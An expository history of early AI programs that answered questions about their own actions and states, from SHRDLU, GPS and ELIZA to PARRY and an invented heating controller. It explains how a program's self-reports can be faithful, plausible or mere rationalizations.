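# Early AI Programs That Reported on Their Own Actions and Reasoning

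## What it takes for a program to report on itself

From the 1960s onward, some artificial intelligence programs could answer typed questions about what they had done, why they had done it and what state they were in. One was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT and described in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973). SHRDLU moved simulated toy blocks about a table at a user's request. It printed the famous answer BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO after the user had asked "why" five times in a row about one of its moves.

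A self-report is a program's statement about its own actions, reasons or internal state. Researchers wanted self-reports for practical reasons. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. He argued that most doctors would reject a program that only took in data and returned a prescription, because they expect to question a consultant. Self-reports also bear on the older question of whether a machine ever acts on its own account. For both purposes, it matters how the program produced the sentence, and a program could produce a sentence like SHRDLU's in several very different ways.

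### A heating controller with four rules

A much smaller, invented program makes this easier to see. A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. This one controls the heating in a single room, using a thermometer, a clock, a boiler switch, and a timetable that the householder has set to 14 degrees for the night and 19 degrees from 7:00. Once a minute it goes through four IF-THEN rules. When the conditions after IF hold, the program does whatever follows THEN.

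- Frost rule: IF the water in the pipes is below 4 degrees, THEN switch the boiler on.
- Hold rule: IF the room is a degree or more below the target, THEN switch the boiler on.
- Warm-up rule: IF a higher target is coming, and the minutes left are no more than ten for each degree the room still lacks, THEN adopt that target now and switch the boiler on.
- Off rule: IF the room is a degree or more above the target, THEN switch the boiler off.

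The program tries the first three only while the boiler is off, and it stops at the first one whose conditions hold.

At 6:10 one morning, the room is at 14 degrees. It must warm by five degrees by 7:00, which will take fifty minutes, so the warm-up rule applies and the boiler comes on. The boiler goes off at 7:10, when the room is at 20, and comes on again at 8:20, when the room has cooled to 18 and the hold rule applies. At 8:25 the householder types, "Why did you switch on at 6:10?"

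Many of the early programs worked with goals as well as rules. A goal is a state that the program works to bring about, here a room at 19 degrees by 7:00. A subgoal is a smaller goal that serves a larger one. To warm the room, the controller must run the boiler, and to run the boiler, it must start the pump and light the gas. Linking each subgoal to the goal it serves produces a goal tree. If the householder asks why the pump started, the program can go up one level and print TO RUN THE BOILER, then TO WARM THE ROOM, and so on until it reaches the timetable, where the only answer left is that the householder set it. SHRDLU explained its actions by moving up a similar structure, and its answer at the top level was BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO.

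Both programs have a restricted domain, meaning a small and fully specified subject. SHRDLU's was a table, a box and some blocks. Winograd chose this domain because a program could not handle language without knowledge of the world, yet it was "clearly folly" to think of giving a program everything a person brings to a conversation. In a tiny world he could give the program a "deep kind of knowledge". The restriction also makes self-report much easier. The controller can do two things, for four reasons, so its programmer can list nearly every question worth asking about its behavior and provide a source for each answer.

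### Four sources for one answer

The quickest method is to store a sentence. Suppose the controller at first had only the hold and off rules, and the programmer attached the words I SWITCHED ON BECAUSE THE ROOM WAS BELOW ITS TARGET to the switching-on instruction. The sentence was true every time. Then the programmer added the warm-up rule and forgot to change the sentence. When the controller switched on at 6:10 this morning, the room and its target were both at 14, so the stored sentence is false.

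Swartout called this "canned text" and described the same fault. A programmer can change the code and the text independently, so it is hard to guarantee that they agree. The programmer must also foresee every question. If the householder asks how cold the room was, this version has nothing to print. Stored sentences can still be accurate when used for a narrow purpose. Swartout's example was an error message, THE PATIENT IS TOO YOUNG TO BE TREATED BY THIS PROGRAM, for someone who tries to use a program meant for adult patients on an infant. The message is correct as long as it stays together with the age test.

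Another version reads its answer from a variable, a named slot in memory that holds one value at a time. The controller has slots for the room temperature, the target, the last command to the boiler, and the rule that last switched the boiler on. At 6:15 that last slot holds the warm-up rule, and the program correctly prints I SWITCHED ON TO REACH 19 DEGREES BY 7:00. By 8:25 the hold rule has overwritten it, and the program prints I SWITCHED ON BECAUSE THE ROOM WAS BELOW ITS TARGET. This is the same false sentence as before, but it comes from a different fault, the loss of the earlier value.

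Another weakness of variables is that they can record a command without showing whether it was carried out. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described finding it too hot upstairs in his house and wondering which of two thermostats had the temperature wrong. Neither was wrong; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. The system could not detect this, so it could not report it. Likewise, a slot that reads OFF in the invented controller shows that the program sent a command, but not whether the boiler turned off.

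A trace is a record, made while a program runs, of the steps it took. To make one, the programmer pairs the instruction that throws the switch with another that adds a line to a list. The line for 6:10 gives the time, the warm-up rule, the room temperature of 14, the coming target of 19, the fifty minutes left and the fifty minutes needed. From it the program can print I SWITCHED ON BECAUSE THE ROOM WAS AT 14 AND NEEDED 50 MINUTES TO REACH 19. The program can still give this correct answer at 8:25 or next week, provided it keeps the list. The trace contains only what the programmer arranged to record. It has no line for 6:00, when no rule applied, so the program cannot use it to explain why the boiler stayed off then.

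The last version inspects its own code. The rules are stored in the computer's memory, where another part of the program can read them and turn them into English. When someone asks how it picks a starting time, the controller prints I ALLOW TEN MINUTES FOR EACH DEGREE THE ROOM LACKS. It can also work out what would have happened under other conditions. If the room had been at 16 with the same timetable, it would have lacked three degrees and needed thirty minutes, so the boiler would have stayed off at 6:10. This version is much weaker at explaining what actually happened. Three rules can switch the boiler on, and the code doesn't show which one did so this morning. If the householder changed the ten minutes to twelve at 8:00, the program's answer at 8:25 would describe a rule that did not exist at 6:10.

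McCarthy thought that introspection was in principle easier for programs than for people, because a program's entire memory is open to inspection. He allowed that a program could predict its own reaction to a particular input, given enough storage for the calculation. But he saw that programs could not always forecast their own futures, because someone could write one that read its forecast and then did something else. SHRDLU was far from this limit because, as Winograd noted, it could not examine the details of its own programs.

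Here is how the versions do on five questions at 8:25.

| Question | Fixed text | Current variables | Trace | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you switch on at 6:10? | Wrong reason | Wrong reason | Right | Three candidate rules, no way to choose |
| Is the boiler on now? | No answer | Right, if the boiler obeyed | Right, if the boiler obeyed | No answer |
| How warm was the room at 6:10? | No answer | Wrong: gives the present 18 | Right: 14 | No answer |
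| How do you pick a starting time? | No answer | No answer | One example | Right |
| Would you have switched on at 6:10 with the room at 16? | No answer | No answer | No answer | Right: no |

A program can combine sources. The digitalis program that Swartout studied used its code to describe how it adjusted for high calcium in any patient, and its trace to describe what it had done for a particular patient. But even a controller with all four sources would have no record of why it allows ten minutes per degree. That figure comes from the installer, who timed the radiators and wrote the results in a notebook.

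### Faithfulness, coverage and rationalization

A self-report is faithful when it describes the process that actually produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The false sentence about 6:10 is plausible because heating usually does come on because a room is too cold, and a householder who has just got out of bed has no reason to doubt it. In an example with higher stakes, Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a judge who reads a program's prediction that an offender will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's reasoning. They suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

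Coverage is the share of a program's workings that it can report on, and it is separate from faithfulness. The controller's trace is faithful but has little coverage. The program went through its rules about 145 times between 6:00 and 8:25, and the trace has three lines. The simple thermostat in McCarthy's example has no coverage. He was willing, partly as a provocation, to ascribe three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about whether the heat was on or about its own beliefs.

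A rationalization is an explanation composed afterwards to be plausible, without access to the process it explains. Suppose the programmer adds a separate sentence-writer that receives only the fact that the boiler came on at 6:10 and a large stock of things people have written about heating. It might produce I WANTED THE ROOM WARM FOR YOUR BREAKFAST. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed a similar component, which learns from examples of explanations to write text about a model's decisions, and observed that it has no guarantee of faithfulness. The sentence-writer could also, by chance, print I STARTED EARLY TO REACH 19 BY 7:00. That matches what happened, but it is still a rationalization, and the householder could not rely on the next explanation.

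For this reason, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, called for what they termed fidelity, meaning that a program should build its explanations directly from the knowledge it used to solve the problem. They ruled out sentences written in advance, for much the same reason as Swartout. The requirement is sound, but meeting it takes care. A trace exists only because a programmer wrote instructions to record it, and an instruction in the wrong place would produce a false trace, worded as confidently as a true one.

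Anyone who doubts the controller's report can check it by reading four rules, but current language models can't be checked this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot directly observe how a model reaches a decision, so they must judge faithfulness by indirect measures, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

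The wording of a report doesn't show what produced it. Every version of the controller prints "I", and so would the sentence-writer. In the digitalis program, I DO THE FOLLOWING STEPS came from the code and I CHECKED SENSITIVITY came from the trace, but a reader could not tell this from the pronoun. A programmer puts the "I" into a sentence pattern, which takes the same effort whatever process produces the report. Winograd himself warned that "the surface appearance" of a program's output can be deceptive. Follow-up questions reveal more. The householder could ask about 6:10 at 6:15 and again at 8:25, or ask what the temperature was at 6:10. The householder could also change a rule and see whether the explanation changes.

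### Two kinds of autonomy

SHRDLU's answer also traces the program's conduct back to someone else's wish. The philosophical vocabulary for this came later. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation and separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. In a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, he wrote that something is autonomous from somebody and with regard to something. It may be free to plan, for instance, but lack permission to act. He reserved "goal autonomy" for a system with its own motives, as opposed to one that carries out orders with some latitude about when and how.

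Executive autonomy is choosing the means to a given goal without step-by-step instruction. The controller has a little of this, since the householder asked only for 19 degrees at 7:00 and the program worked out the 6:10 time itself. Goal autonomy is adopting, ranking or refusing goals for reasons of one's own. The controller has none, because it cannot weigh 19 degrees against the gas bill or refuse the request.

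In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals, which it derives from deeper "motivations". In their example, greed is not a goal, because it specifies no state of affairs to achieve, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Similarly, a programmer could give the heating controller a thrift that grows with the price of gas and sometimes lowers the target temperature to 17. On their account, the lower target might well count as the controller's own goal, though a sceptic would reply that the thrift belongs to the programmer.

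A program can act autonomously without reporting on itself, and it can report autonomy it lacks. If the trace were deleted, the controller would still turn the boiler on at 6:10. If the sentence I DECIDED THAT 19 WAS TOO WARM were stored in the controller, it would print it, although it has no rule that could make such a decision. A faithful report is better evidence. The trace entry for 6:10 shows that the program worked out a starting time nobody gave it, which is executive autonomy on a very small scale. The programs that followed SHRDLU gave longer and more detailed accounts of themselves, and their history bears on whether self-report ever showed more than this, either substantial executive autonomy or any goal autonomy.

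## Early theories, and programs that reported attitudes and feelings, 1950 to 1973

### What theorists expected

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists things that people thought no machine would ever do, including enjoying strawberries and cream and being the subject of its own thought. Turing granted that nobody could show a machine thinking about itself without first showing that it had thoughts. But people who worked with machines already spoke of the subject matter of a machine's operations, such as the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0 while a machine was solving it. Turing argued that a machine could be its own subject matter in the same sense, for instance when it helped to write its own programs or predicted the effect of a change in its own structure. He expected machines to do this before long.

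Such a machine uses information about itself but need not report it to anyone. Truthful self-report is a handicap in the imitation game, the conversational test in Turing's paper. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and would soon lose if he wrote only the truth. In Turing's sample answer, he claims to have shingled hair with strands about nine inches long. A machine then takes the man's place. Nobody checks what the players write about themselves against the facts.

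John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which came closer to having the material for a self-report. It would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them by logic. In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises, put into English, include "I am at the desk", "the car is at home" and "I want to be at the airport", along with general facts about walking and driving. The conclusion is to walk to the car and drive to the airport. In these premises, "I" is the name of an object, just as "the desk" and "the car" are.

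McCarthy wanted users to be able to change the Advice Taker's behavior by telling it something new, without rewriting its code. A program built this way could also print any premise it held about itself, as well as the premises behind a decision if it had recorded them. But the Advice Taker was only a design, and McCarthy did not defend ascribing beliefs to thermostats until twenty years later.

In *Minds and Machines* (1960), the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what it would mean for a machine to know its own state. He used the example of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that is always in one of a fixed list of states. A table gives, for each state, what the machine prints and which state it enters next. Suppose the table makes the machine print I AM IN STATE A whenever it is in state A. Someone might ask how the machine found this out. Putnam thought the question was peculiar, because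 being in state A leads directly to the printing, without the machine examining anything.

To report that flip-flop 36 is on, however, the machine would need some way to detect the condition of its own parts. A flip-flop is a circuit that holds one of two values, and state A might physically consist of that circuit being on, but circuits are not in the machine's table. Putnam compared this to a person, who can report a pain without consulting evidence but can't report what their nerves are doing in that way. Because the old puzzles about mind and body also arise for a machine, he concluded that they were about logic and language and did not show anything special about people.

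Putnam's machine is an unusual case of a stored sentence because I AM IN STATE A stays true as long as the table links it only to state A. The heating controller's stored sentence, by contrast, became false when its programmer added a rule. Putnam's sentence is faithful, but its coverage is tiny, since it gives no information about how the machine got into state A or what that state makes it do.

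### Minsky's self-model

A machine also needs a way to answer questions for which nobody has stored a sentence. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed a method that he thought applied to people too. He defined a model of a thing, for a particular observer, as something the observer can use to answer questions about that thing. A creature that can answer questions about the world without trying everything out must therefore contain a model of the world. The creature is part of the world, so its world model includes a self-model, a representation of itself that it consults to answer questions about itself.

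Minsky called the creature M and its self-model M*. The creature consults M* to answer how tall it is. To answer what kind of thing it is, it has to describe M* as a whole, which requires a model of its self-model, M**. Minsky admitted he could not yet explain how a machine would recognize which model a question required.

He used the scheme to explain why people give such confused answers about their own minds. He thought a person's model of the world has two loosely joined parts, one for physical matters, such as what holds an object up, and one for goals and meanings, such as who put it there and why. The self-model is divided in the same way. A man asked about his own nature describes the rough shape of his self-model, so he answers that he has a mind as well as a body. He has difficulty saying more because the boundary between the two parts is blurred and their connections are complicated.

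Minsky treated free will in the same way. He argued that people recognize rules in some of their own mental activity and find none in the rest. They dislike the idea of being controlled by either rules or chance, so they add a will to their self-model. Nobody can describe this will in any detail, because as soon as people notice a regularity in it, they assign that regularity to the part with rules.

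Minsky expected intelligent machines to be just as confused and stubborn about such questions. He wrote that the strength of a conviction about mind or free will "tells us nothing about the man or about the machine" beyond what it tells us about the self-model. A self-model adds a difficulty that the heating controller didn't have, because a program can read its self-model correctly and print exactly what it finds, but the report will still be wrong if the self-model is inaccurate.

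Minsky did not think that self-models had to be poor, however. A machine can contain a complete description of itself without paradox. Mathematicians can construct a Turing machine that prints its own full description and still has room for other work, and it can use the description to calculate what it would do in some imagined situation. A machine cannot analyze each step while taking it, because it would never get past the first one. With enough memory, though, it can record a state and examine it afterwards, which is a good argument for keeping a trace. Minsky also thought that any advanced problem solver would have to plan, and would therefore need "facilities for representing and analyzing its own goals and resources".

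### The printed trace of the General Problem Solver

In 1957, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon started work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program that kept track of its goals. GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation didn't fit the current situation, GPS set up a subgoal of changing the situation so that it would. In one task, GPS had to turn one logical formula into another using a short list of permitted rules. As it ran, it printed each goal it took up, whether to transform one formula into another, reduce a particular difference, or apply a particular rule.

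Newell and Simon wanted to know whether people solve problems in the same way as their program. The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, a report on a 1958 summer institute, set a standard for such work: a simulation should take the same inputs as a human subject and produce roughly the same symbolic outputs. Newell and Simon gave a student the kind of logic problem their program solved and asked him to think aloud. They then compared the transcript with the program's trace a few lines at a time.

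*GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961) compared a student's remarks while solving a problem with the steps GPS took, and found that many of them matched. Both the student and GPS would find a difference between two formulas and name a rule that might remove it. In other places they differed. Once, the student dealt with two forms of a rule in a single remark, while GPS considered them one at a time. He may also have considered them one at a time and mentioned only the result, so the difference could be in his report rather than his thinking.

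*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) quoted Newell's admission that a person could judge each match, but that there were "no available techniques for quantifying" such a comparison.

Newell and Simon did not need GPS to answer questions because they could read the trace themselves. To find out why GPS had applied a rule, a researcher looked back up the page for the goal the rule served. GPS printed the same lines whatever the reader wanted to know. It had no procedures for reading a typed question and printing only the answer, but SHRDLU, a decade later, did.

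### Aldous and its "introspection"

The psychologist John Loehlin wrote a program called Aldous to simulate a personality, and described it in publications in 1962 and 1963. Aldous's world consisted of objects that Loehlin coded as numbers. Part of each number gave the features by which Aldous could recognize the object, and the rest determined what the object might do to Aldous.

Aldous began each encounter with recognition, comparing the object's features with what it had in memory. If it had encountered the object before, it retrieved the attitude it had built up. For a new object, it used its attitudes toward the broader classes the object belonged to, so its reactions were still consistent.

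Aldous then calculated the strength of its emotional reaction in terms of attraction, anger and fear, using the remembered attitude and any feeling left over from recent encounters. The leftover feeling served as a mood, so the same object could produce a different reaction after unpleasant encounters.

Aldous then acted on its strongest emotion. Attraction led it to approach, anger to attack and fear to withdraw. When two emotions were nearly equal, they interfered with each other. Loehlin also made two versions, Decisive Aldous and Hesitant Aldous, that differed in how readily they acted.

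Finally, Aldous learned by adjusting its stored attitudes according to whether the object had satisfied, frustrated or injured it. A single bad experience changed attitudes greatly in Loehlin's Radical Aldous but very little in his Conservative Aldous.

Loehlin could also have Aldous print its memories, which showed its attitudes toward the things it had met. He called this "introspection". The printout was faithful in one respect, because Aldous would use the same attitudes in its next encounter. "Fear" on the printout stood for a quantity that made withdrawal more likely, and Loehlin did not claim that it meant anything more. Because each attitude was a running total, the printout could show that Aldous feared an object but not which encounters had produced the fear, much as the heating controller's variable did not preserve the 6:10 rule. The printout also did not show the procedure that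 turned experiences into attitudes.

In *The Computer Simulation of Behaviour* (1970), the psychologist Michael Apter complained that Aldous only reacted. He wanted to see "the possibility of Aldous planning rather than reacting to the current situation", and he wanted it to be able to change both its attitudes and the settings that governed how it formed them.

This limited what Aldous could have reported, even with a better printout. Anyone asking why GPS had applied a rule could trace the reason up through several levels of goals. Aldous withdrew from an object because its fear was the strongest of three quantities. It had no goal in withdrawing, and it could not choose which object it would meet next. In the terms Castelfranchi later introduced, it had almost no executive autonomy to describe.

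### ELIZA's "I"

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, an MIT program that used "I" freely but had no attitudes. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, which triggered a decomposition rule that cut the sentence into pieces. A reassembly rule then put some of the pieces into a template. In its best-known version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist.

Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". One of ELIZA's rules matches YOU, then any words, then ME. It puts the words in between, here HATE, into the frame WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I … YOU, and ELIZA prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. If the user had typed "admire" instead of "hate", the same rule would have produced WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I ADMIRE YOU.

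The "I" is part of the frame. ELIZA had no slot in memory for hatred or admiration, so the sentence could not report either one, accurately or inaccurately. Colby and colleagues recalled that Descartes, in 1637, had imagined a machine that exclaims that it is being hurt when someone touches it in a certain place. That machine at least responds to something that happens to it, whereas ELIZA's words about itself depended only on the user's words. ELIZA also needed few assertions about itself, since a therapist can return nearly everything as a question.

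### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, wanted a program whose remarks did depend on something inside it. Colby, Weber and Hilf described PARRY in *Artificial Paranoia* (1971). The program played a paranoid patient in a first interview with a psychiatrist. The patient was a single man of 28 who worked in a post office, had beaten up a bookmaker over an unpaid bet, and now believed that the underworld was out to get him.

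They also gave it three variables, for fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20. A physical threat raised fear and an insult raised anger, by this formula:

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

Here r is a fraction that depends on the remark. For example, an insult with an invented r of 0.3 raises anger by 6 if anger is at 0. A second such insult, arriving while anger is still at 6, raises it by only 4.2, because less of the scale is left.

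After each exchange, PARRY's anger fell by 1 and its fear by 0.3. Without further provocation, an anger of 6 would therefore fade after six exchanges and a fear of 6 after twenty. Mistrust rose whenever fear or anger did, but fell by only 0.05 per exchange. Its minimum also rose with every provocation, so an interviewer who provoked PARRY could bring its anger and fear back down but could not return its mistrust to its original level. Colby and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

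PARRY searched each remark in a fixed order, first for a hint that it was mentally ill, then for mentions of the Mafia, then for sensitive subjects such as its family or its looks, and then for words like "police" or "bets" that led toward its delusions. Next it checked for comments on its relationship with the interviewer, such as "I don't believe you". If it found none of these, it checked its levels of fear and anger before giving an ordinary answer. High fear produced a suspicious question about the interviewer's motives, and extreme fear made it print BYE and end the interview. High anger without high fear produced a verbal attack. A compliment normally lowered fear, anger and mistrust, but if mistrust was high enough, it raised anger instead.

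Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, explained that PARRY picked most of its replies from lists of ready-made sentences, such as a list of hostile counterattacks, instead of building them word by word. So PARRY, unlike ELIZA, had internal states that affected its choice of words. Whether the words reported those states is a separate question, and the interviews that Colby and colleagues printed with their own commentary include several examples that bear on it.

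In one interview, PARRY's fear level had risen considerably by the time the interviewer asked whether it was afraid of the underworld. It printed THE MAFIA ARE THE WORST GANGSTERS. In another, fear was above the threshold at which PARRY stopped discussing the Mafia, and it answered the same kind of question with I'D RATHER NOT DISCUSS IT. A psychiatrist could reasonably and correctly infer fear from this answer, because high fear caused PARRY to choose it. But the answer was only a symptom of fear, since PARRY did not use the number it stored for fear to report whether it was afraid.

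When an interviewer remarked that it seemed hostile, PARRY printed SOME OF YOUR REMARKS ANNOY ME. This was true in the sense that its anger had gone up a few exchanges earlier, when the interviewer expressed doubt. But the reply came from the routine for comments on the relationship, and Colby and colleagues described the responses of such routines as "fairly independent" of the current situation. PARRY might well have printed the same sentence with its anger near zero. In another interview, PARRY printed NO when asked whether it was depressed, although it had no variable for depression that could have made the answer true or false.

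### What the psychiatrists tested

In informal trials, 23 of the 25 psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY called it paranoid. The other two thought it was brain-damaged because it understood so little of what they typed. Colby wanted a stricter test, and he and his colleagues reported a formal experiment in *A Resemblance Test*.

Eight psychiatrists each conducted two interviews by teletype, one with a person hospitalized with paranoia and one with either a weakly or a strongly paranoid version of PARRY. Nobody told them that a program was involved. They rated the paranoia in each reply, and in each interviewee overall, from 0 to 9. One of the experimenters corrected spelling mistakes in the messages to PARRY, but not in those to the human patients. The experimenters also sent transcripts to 105 psychiatrists chosen at random, of whom 33 returned usable ratings. Each set included an interview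 with a patient who was not paranoid. Nearly everyone gave that patient zeros, so the teletype alone did not make people seem paranoid.

Of the 41 psychiatrists, 15 gave PARRY the higher final rating for paranoia, 20 gave it to the human patient, and 6 rated them equal. Colby and colleagues took this near-balance as evidence that PARRY was a good simulation. The evidence looks weaker when the two versions are considered separately. Of the 17 judges of the strong version, 11 rated it above the patient and 2 rated it below, while 18 of the 24 judges of the weak version rated it below. The near-balance came partly from combining a version that seemed more paranoid than the patients with one that seemed less paranoid. The experiment does show that the settings worked as Colby intended, since turning them up made psychiatrists see more paranoia.

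Colby and Hilf next sent pairs of transcripts, one of PARRY and one of a paranoid patient, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of a computing society. This time they told them that one of each pair was a program and asked which one. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, added a version of PARRY that ignored the interviewer and printed its stored replies at random. They sent transcripts of that version to 200 more psychiatrists.

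| Judges who replied | Version of PARRY | Correctly picked out the program |
|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists | Normal | 21 (51%) |
| 67 computer scientists | Normal | 32 (48%) |
| 69 psychiatrists | Random replies | 34 (49%) |

All of these results are close to what guessing would produce. The result for the random version is the most damaging, because that version used no fear, anger or mistrust to choose its words and judges still could not pick it out. In *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1975) therefore concluded that the test was "weak and nonchallenging". They had also conceded that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews.

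More detailed ratings did separate the versions. On a 0 to 9 scale for disordered thought, psychiatrists rated the random version 5.94 on average, the normal version 3.78, and the human patients 2.29 in one experiment and 2.99 in the other. Colby and Hilf had asked for ratings on twelve such scales, and judges found PARRY angrier and more suspicious than the patients, but less deluded. They found no significant difference in depression, although PARRY had no variable for it.

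None of these tests measured faithfulness, because the judges compared PARRY's words with patients' words and no one compared them with the values of the program's variables. Faithfulness might even have counted against PARRY, since the program, as in Turing's game, did well by giving a believable account of a person. For example, I BEAT UP A BOOKIE WHO DID NOT PAY OFF is convincing as something this patient would tell a psychiatrist, but false as a report about the program.

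Colby accepted much of this. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) agreed that behavior like a patient's does not show that the same mechanisms produced it, calling the point "so true as to be an A-I truism". He also thought it a weighty criticism that the stored replies might seem paranoid whatever rules selected them. He answered, correctly, that random selection gave worse ratings, which is evidence that the rules improved the conversation. To test whether PARRY's self-reports were faithful, someone would instead have to set its fear variable first to 2 and then to 18, ask each time whether it was afraid, and check whether the answer changed to match. PARRY was not built to pass such a test. When Colby and Hilf listed the program's deficiencies in 1972, they wrote that a better model would need the ability "to examine and report on its own states".

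## How SHRDLU answered questions about its own actions, 1968 to 1973

SHRDLU, which the Computer History Museum dates to 1968–70, answered questions about its actions by looking for a record of the action and turning part of that record into English. PARRY, by contrast, printed sentences about fear without consulting the number it stored for fear. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding*, wrote that SHRDLU had "a simple model of its own mentality" and could discuss its plans and actions as well as carry them out. This model was mainly a list of the goals the program had pursued, including when and why it had pursued each one.

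### Goals that set up other goals

SHRDLU's robot was a drawing on a display screen. It had one hand and a table with a box, three pyramids and several blocks. The hand picked up an object by moving to the middle of its top face and switching on an imaginary magnet. Winograd supplied the size, shape, color and position of every object at the start, so the program never had to look for this information. The hand's only basic actions were moving to a position, taking hold and letting go. Larger tasks, such as building a stack, combined these actions.

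He wrote the program's knowledge of this world in PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt had designed. A PLANNER program has a data base of facts, such as which block supports which, and a set of procedures called theorems. Each theorem gives the steps for achieving one kind of goal, and a step can be a further goal. Given a goal, PLANNER first checks whether a fact already satisfies it. If none does, PLANNER looks for a theorem to achieve it.

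Suppose the hand is holding block B2 and the goal is to grasp B1. The grasping theorem finds the hand full, so it sets up the goal of getting rid of B2. The theorem for getting rid of things tries to put B2 on the table, or on anything else if that fails. To put B2 on the table, the program must find an empty space and put B2 at exactly that spot, so it must move the hand there. At this moment PLANNER is working on five goals at once:

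- grasp B1
- get rid of B2
- put B2 on the table
- put B2 at a particular spot
- move the hand to that spot

In his 1973 account, Winograd used this stack of goals to explain how the program answered "why" questions. The program put B2 on the table TO GET RID OF IT, and it got rid of B2 to grasp B1, which was the next goal up. But the stack exists only while the program is working on the command. By the time the user can type a question, the hand is holding B1 and PLANNER has finished with all five goals, so the program needed a lasting record.

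### What SHRDLU stored, and when

Winograd added two instructions, MEMORY and MEMOREND, to the theorems whose use he wanted the program to record. MEMORY, at the start of a theorem, records the time and marks the theorem as the reason for any subgoals it sets up. MEMOREND, at the end, creates an event record, which is a stored entry for one past action.

If the action was to put B1 on B2, the program records (#PUTON E1 :B1 :B2), where E1 is a name it makes up for the event. With the name, it stores a starting time, an ending time and a reason. The times come from a clock that starts at 0 and advances by 1 with every motion. The reason is the name of another event, the nearest recorded goal above this one. A goal that came straight from the user's sentence has no event above it, so the program stores a symbol meaning "because you asked me to".

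This arrangement helped keep SHRDLU's explanations faithful, because the theorem that set up a subgoal also recorded the reason for it. The program didn't have to work out afterwards which goal an action had served. But unlike the heating controller's trace, SHRDLU's event records gave only the goal above, not the conditions that had made a rule apply.

The program also kept a separate list of movements. Each time an object moved, the program added the object's name and new location. It could use this list to work out where any object had been at any earlier time, without storing a new description of the scene after every move. Kane, Platonov and Schubert (2020), in *History-Aware Question Answering in a Blocks World Dialogue System*, argued that this kind of memory is useful because people working with such a system may need to refer to past states to return to an earlier arrangement or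 diagnose a mistake.

SHRDLU planned a whole action before it moved anything on the screen. The theorems, including MEMORY and MEMOREND, ran during the planning, and the hand carried out the resulting list of moves afterward. The event records must therefore describe the plan, but they were also true of the action because the drawn hand always did what the plan specified. Winograd noted that the program could in theory send the same commands to a physical robot. A real hand might drop a block, and the record would still show that the program had put it on the stack. McCarthy's heating system had the same weakness when its valve stuck.

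### From the green pyramid up to the user's command

The best-known questions in Winograd's sample dialogue concern a command to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The program chose a large green cube that had nothing on it. It put the large red block on the table and the green cube on top of it. Then it moved a green pyramid off the other red block, a small cube, and put that cube on top of the stack.

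The program's later answers contain enough information to draw most of the goal tree. The record names and clock readings below are invented, on the assumption that each trip of the hand advances the clock by one and that the table had room for the pyramid. The reason for each record is the nearest record above it at the next level out.

- E1: stack up the three blocks (10 to 18), because the user asked
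  - E2: put the large red block on the table (10 to 12)
  - E3: put the large green cube on the red block (12 to 14)
  - E4: put the red cube on the green cube (14 to 18)
    - E5: clean off the red cube (14 to 16)
      - E6: get rid of the green pyramid (14 to 16)
        - E7: put the green pyramid on the table (14 to 16)

The tree leaves out the records for letting go of each block. The user then had the program move the red cube onto a different green cube and put the green pyramid back on top of it.

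The user then asked whether the program had touched any pyramid before that last placement, and it printed YES, THE GREEN ONE. To answer, it had to identify which placement the user meant, look up the time of that placement in its record, and search for an earlier event involving a pyramid.

The next question was "when did you pick it up?" The program had no record of picking up the pyramid, because it recorded a pick-up only when the user had ordered one. Winograd filled this gap with a theorem called TCTE-PICKUP. If the hand put an object somewhere, it must have picked the object up first, so the theorem searches the stored events for occasions when the program put the object down or got rid of it. When it finds one, it creates a new record:

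- E8: pick up the green pyramid (16 to 16), because of E6

To answer "when", the program names the command it was carrying out at the time. In this tree, that means going up from E8 to E1. It printed WHILE I WAS STACKING UP, followed by descriptions of the three blocks. It did not print a clock reading, which would have been misleading because the theorem gives the pick-up the time at which the program finished getting rid of the object. In the invented timings, the hand took hold of the pyramid earlier, at 15.

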